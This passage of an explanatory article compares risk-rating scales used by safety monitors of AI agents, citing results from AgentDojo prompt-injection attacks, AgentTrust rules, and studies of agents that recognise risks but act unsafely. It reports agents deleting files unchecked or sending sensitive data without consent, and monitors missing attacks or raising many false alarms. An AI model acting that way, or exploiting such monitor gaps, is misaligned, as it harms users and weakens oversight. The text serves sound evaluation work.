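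The level descriptions may be part of the reason. The prompt reserves 0 for cases with no risky request, no risky action and no attack by a third party. It uses 0.5 for a harmless action that helps with a malicious request, or for cases where "there is controversy". If an email contains an attacker's instructions but the agent ignores them and opens the user's calendar as asked, the step doesn't clearly qualify for 0, because there has been an attack, but it doesn't fit the description of 0.5 either. GPT-4o may have given such steps 0.5 because no level suited them.

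TS-Guard's 0.5s may instead come from its training data. In part of that data, Mou and colleagues gave 0.5 to calls that served an attacker without causing severe damage. The attacks in AgentDojo use ordinary tools, such as one for sending email, so TS-Guard may have detected an attack and rated it mild.

Before that training, Qwen2.5-7B gave 62% of all steps a rating of 0.5, including more than half of the unsafe ones. Because the ratings clustered this way, an operator who stopped every step rated 0.5 would have interrupted most of the safe steps, and one who let them all run would have missed most of the unsafe ones. Training reduced the share of steps rated 0.5 to 15%.

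GPT-4o and TS-Guard have similar AUROCs (0.89 and 0.93), but if an operator can accept false alarms on only 5% of safe steps, GPT-4o catches about 24% of unsafe steps and TS-Guard about 76%. GPT-4o's strictest threshold, which stops only steps rated 1, produces false alarms on 20.9% of safe steps, so the operator would have to stop a random quarter or so of the steps rated 1. With TS-Guard, the operator could stop every step rated 1 and about 64% of those rated 0.5.

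GPT-4o does so badly at 5% because it gave its top rating to 181 safe steps as well as 349 unsafe ones. These figures don't show whether it could tell the two groups apart on a finer scale.

The same threshold can also produce very different false-alarm rates on different sets of actions. At a threshold of 0.5, TS-Guard's false-alarm rate is 7.4% on AgentDojo but 46.1% on steps from another test set, AgentHarm. AgentHarm's safe steps come from requests such as making a nature video and posting it online, and its unsafe steps from requests such as faking a video of two politicians. An operator who chose the threshold using AgentDojo would not have expected that many interruptions.

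### Five levels and one effective cut-off

AgentTrust's rules assign every action a risk level and a verdict. In Yang's guide for labelling test cases, NONE and LOW lead to ALLOW, MEDIUM to WARN, and HIGH and CRITICAL to BLOCK. An action with a warning still runs, so only the boundary between MEDIUM and HIGH determines whether an action is stopped.

On 300 test cases that Yang wrote and labelled, the rules gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time and the right level 73.7% of the time. Many of the wrong levels made no difference to the verdict. In a run with four extra rules for invented web addresses, the system got 73 levels wrong, and in about 35 of these it confused HIGH and CRITICAL. For example, it correctly blocked a command that lets every user of a computer alter a website's files, but rated it HIGH when the label was CRITICAL. Such errors would matter only to an operator who set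 a threshold at CRITICAL.

Early versions had a more serious fault, which held some HIGH and CRITICAL ratings down to MEDIUM. Version 0.3.0 gave the right verdict in 94.0% of the cases but the right level in only 31.3%. An operator who relied on the verdicts would hardly have noticed, but one who blocked only actions rated HIGH or above would have let many dangerous actions run. The next version got 76.7% of the levels right, although it also included 18 new rules and other repairs. Software can therefore compress ratings too, so an operator who finds no ratings near the top of the scale should check the code as well as the model.

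Yang also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge the same 300 actions. In one test it labelled each action ALLOW, WARN, BLOCK or REVIEW. In another it worked inside NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots, and decided only whether each action was safe.

| Method | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 94.6% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with four verdicts | 97.7% | 7.5% |
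| Written rules with DeepSeek-V3 as a second opinion | 99.2% | 9.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96.2% |

The false-alarm rates include warnings on safe actions, even though those actions would still run, so they may overstate the interruptions.

The model seems to have become useless as a filter when its possible answers went from four to two, but the prompt and the surrounding software also changed, so the result can't show how much the number of answers mattered. Yang blames NeMo's design, which suits chatbots better than agents.

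The software used the more severe of the two verdicts, so the second opinion helped catch more dangerous actions but also added false alarms whenever DeepSeek-V3 was too cautious about a routine command. Yang suggests that telling the model about the project's policies might reduce these false alarms.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Sometimes a model misses a risk in the record of an agent's actions that it recognises in a short description. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' recognition of risk in the two formats, using 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. The cases came from a simulated environment where a language model generates the tools' responses.

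Nine models took three tests based on the same cases. In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary of an agent's action and said whether it was risky. One summary described an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model answered the same question about the full record of the agent's work. In the execution test, the model took over as the agent just before the risky step. Another language model then scored the safety of the tested model's actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

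The average pass rate was 99.3% for knowledge, 78.2% for identification and 13.3% for execution. The gap between identification and execution was not clearly smaller in stronger models. An agent may therefore propose an action that it would call risky if asked, which is a reason to have it rate its own actions.

The drop from 99.3% to 78.2% is harder to interpret. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed every case in the first two tests, and the results give no false-alarm rate. The summaries also made the question easier, because a phrase such as "without checking" identifies the problem, while someone reading the full record has to notice that the check is missing. The lower score may partly reflect this extra work, or a lower tendency to answer "yes" about a long record.

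Tang and colleagues built the tests from cases in which agents had already behaved dangerously, so the 13.3% is also not an estimate of how often agents act safely in ordinary use.

The 0-to-3 score combines likelihood and severity, but it has too few values to separate them. If harm can be possible or likely, and mild or severe, there are five cases including no risk, and only four scores. This doesn't affect the pass rates, because only a 3 passes, but an average score doesn't show whether the remaining risks are severe but unlikely or mild but likely.

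Tang and colleagues then added a checker, which was the same model in a separate call. After another call summarised the situation, the checker reviewed the proposed action and explained any problem so that the agent could try again. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% for the plain agent, 45% with safety instructions in its prompt and 69% with the checker.

In one case, the checker's output without a summary was mostly about the date range of some financial data. With a summary, the checker flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive data without the user's consent. A developer could apply the same method to risk ratings by asking for a one-sentence description of what the command does before the number, such as "sends the user's passwords to an outside server without being asked" for the password upload. This might correct some misjudgements,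 but the experiment did not include harmless actions, so a developer would have to measure separately how many more of those the new method stops.

### Decisions that differ in one fact

Matched pairs of situations can show whether a model responds to the facts that make an action dangerous. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, created such pairs by changing one feature of an existing case at a time. For example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in one version and a monitor for intensive-care patients in the other. A rule based only on the command would rate both versions the same.

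They varied six features: the harm in what the action delivers, the number of people or things affected, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on it, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether the action can be undone. A panel of language models checked that each edit had changed only the intended feature.

They also built pairs that differ in whether the agent has any safe way to do what the user asked. A refusal is unnecessary if a safe way exists; otherwise, the agent should warn the user, ask for confirmation, suggest something else or refuse.

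Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on the full set of 1,249 items. The strongest commercial models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of the cases with a safe path and in 26.8% to 40.0% of those without one. For general open-weight models, the ranges were 12.0% to 21.5% and 57.9% to 82.6%. Removing the chance to review an action in advance had a particularly large effect. Models then acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had handled safely in the original version.

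The models in these tests took actions but did not rate them. Judges graded the models' reasoning on a four-level scale, from D0 (no recognition of the risk) to D3 (a description of the harm that could follow). The scale measures how fully the model described the risk, so a minor risk and a disaster can both get D3. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but some still took the unsafe action.

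The pairs could also be used to test risk scales. A tester could keep the action the same, such as the midnight shutdown, and ask the model to rate it in each version. If the model gives 70 for both the video editor and the patient monitor, the tester can ask which shutdown is more dangerous to check whether the model noticed the difference.

### A small controlled comparison of scales

Neither the ToolSafe results nor the DeepSeek comparison isolates the effect of the scale. An experiment that changed only the scale could be quite small:

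1. Take the 1,220 AgentDojo steps that Mou and colleagues labelled, and have at least two current models rate each step in a separate call.
2. Use three scales: LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH; whole numbers from 0 to 10; and whole numbers from 0 to 100. Give all three the same descriptions of the bottom, the middle and the top.
3. Run one of the scales twice, to see how much the ratings change when nothing in the prompt does.
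4. Set a separate threshold on each scale so that 5% of the safe steps are false alarms, then compare the detection rates.

Including the repeat, this takes 4,880 calls per model.

The tester should choose the thresholds on one half of the tasks and measure detection and false alarms on the other half. Otherwise, a scale with more thresholds would have more chances to fit quirks in the data. If no threshold gives 5%, the tester can stop a random share of the steps at the next rating down, as in the GPT-4o calculation, and report the nearest real threshold as well.

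The 352 unsafe steps provide less evidence than 352 independent steps would, because AgentDojo has only 27 attacker goals. If a model's ratings on one scale happen to miss a particular kind of bank transfer, they may miss it in a dozen steps. The tester should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole attacker goals, not single steps, and should keep similar steps in the same half of the data.

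Suppose detection is 60% with words, 72% on a scale from 0 to 10 and 73% on a scale from 0 to 100, and a repeat run differs from the first by two points. The 12-point gain from words to numbers would be worth pursuing if it also held when the attacker goals were resampled. The one-point difference between the numeric scales is smaller than the difference between runs, so it would not be a reason to prefer 0 to 100.

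This experiment would still cover only one kind of danger, because AgentDojo's unsafe steps come from attacks. The scale that works best for them might not work best for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

### Checks on existing logs

An operator can learn a good deal from ratings that the software has already stored, even if nobody has labelled the actions. Suppose a log contains 2,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

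| Rating | Actions | Share of all actions stopped with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 85 | 120 | 7.0% |
| 75 | 150 | 14.5% |
| 60 | 60 | 17.5% |
| 25 | 410 | 38.0% |
| 20 | 80 | 42.0% |
| 15 | 540 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 620 | 100% |

The three most common values (5, 15 and 25) make up 78.5% of the ratings. The model used only eight values, and the entropy formula from the section on clustering gives about 5.4 effective levels. In practice, the scale therefore offers far fewer choices than its 101 numbers suggest. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most of these actions may be about equally harmless.

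The last column is more useful for setting a threshold. If two actions in a thousand are dangerous, the share of all actions stopped is within 0.2 percentage points of the false-alarm rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without labels. An operator with time to review 3% of actions has no suitable threshold here, because the choice is between stopping 1% and stopping 7%. The 120 actions rated 85 are the ones worth rating several more times or sending to a second model.

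Operators can also test the model on commands whose risk is not in doubt. They can ask it to rate a dozen harmless commands, such as listing a folder, and a dozen disastrous ones, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup. None of the commands need to be run. If the worst ones score 75, a threshold of 80 is too high to catch them. This check would have exposed AgentTrust's early fault as soon as a CRITICAL command came back as MEDIUM. The test commands should not repeat examples from the level descriptions, since the model could rate those by matching the words.

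Estimating a detection rate requires a larger set of known dangerous actions. Logs seldom contain enough of them, and an operator who examines only the actions the software stopped will never see the ones it missed. Past incidents and deliberate attacks are better sources, but the estimate may still be rough. If a threshold catches 34 of 40 dangerous actions, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%.
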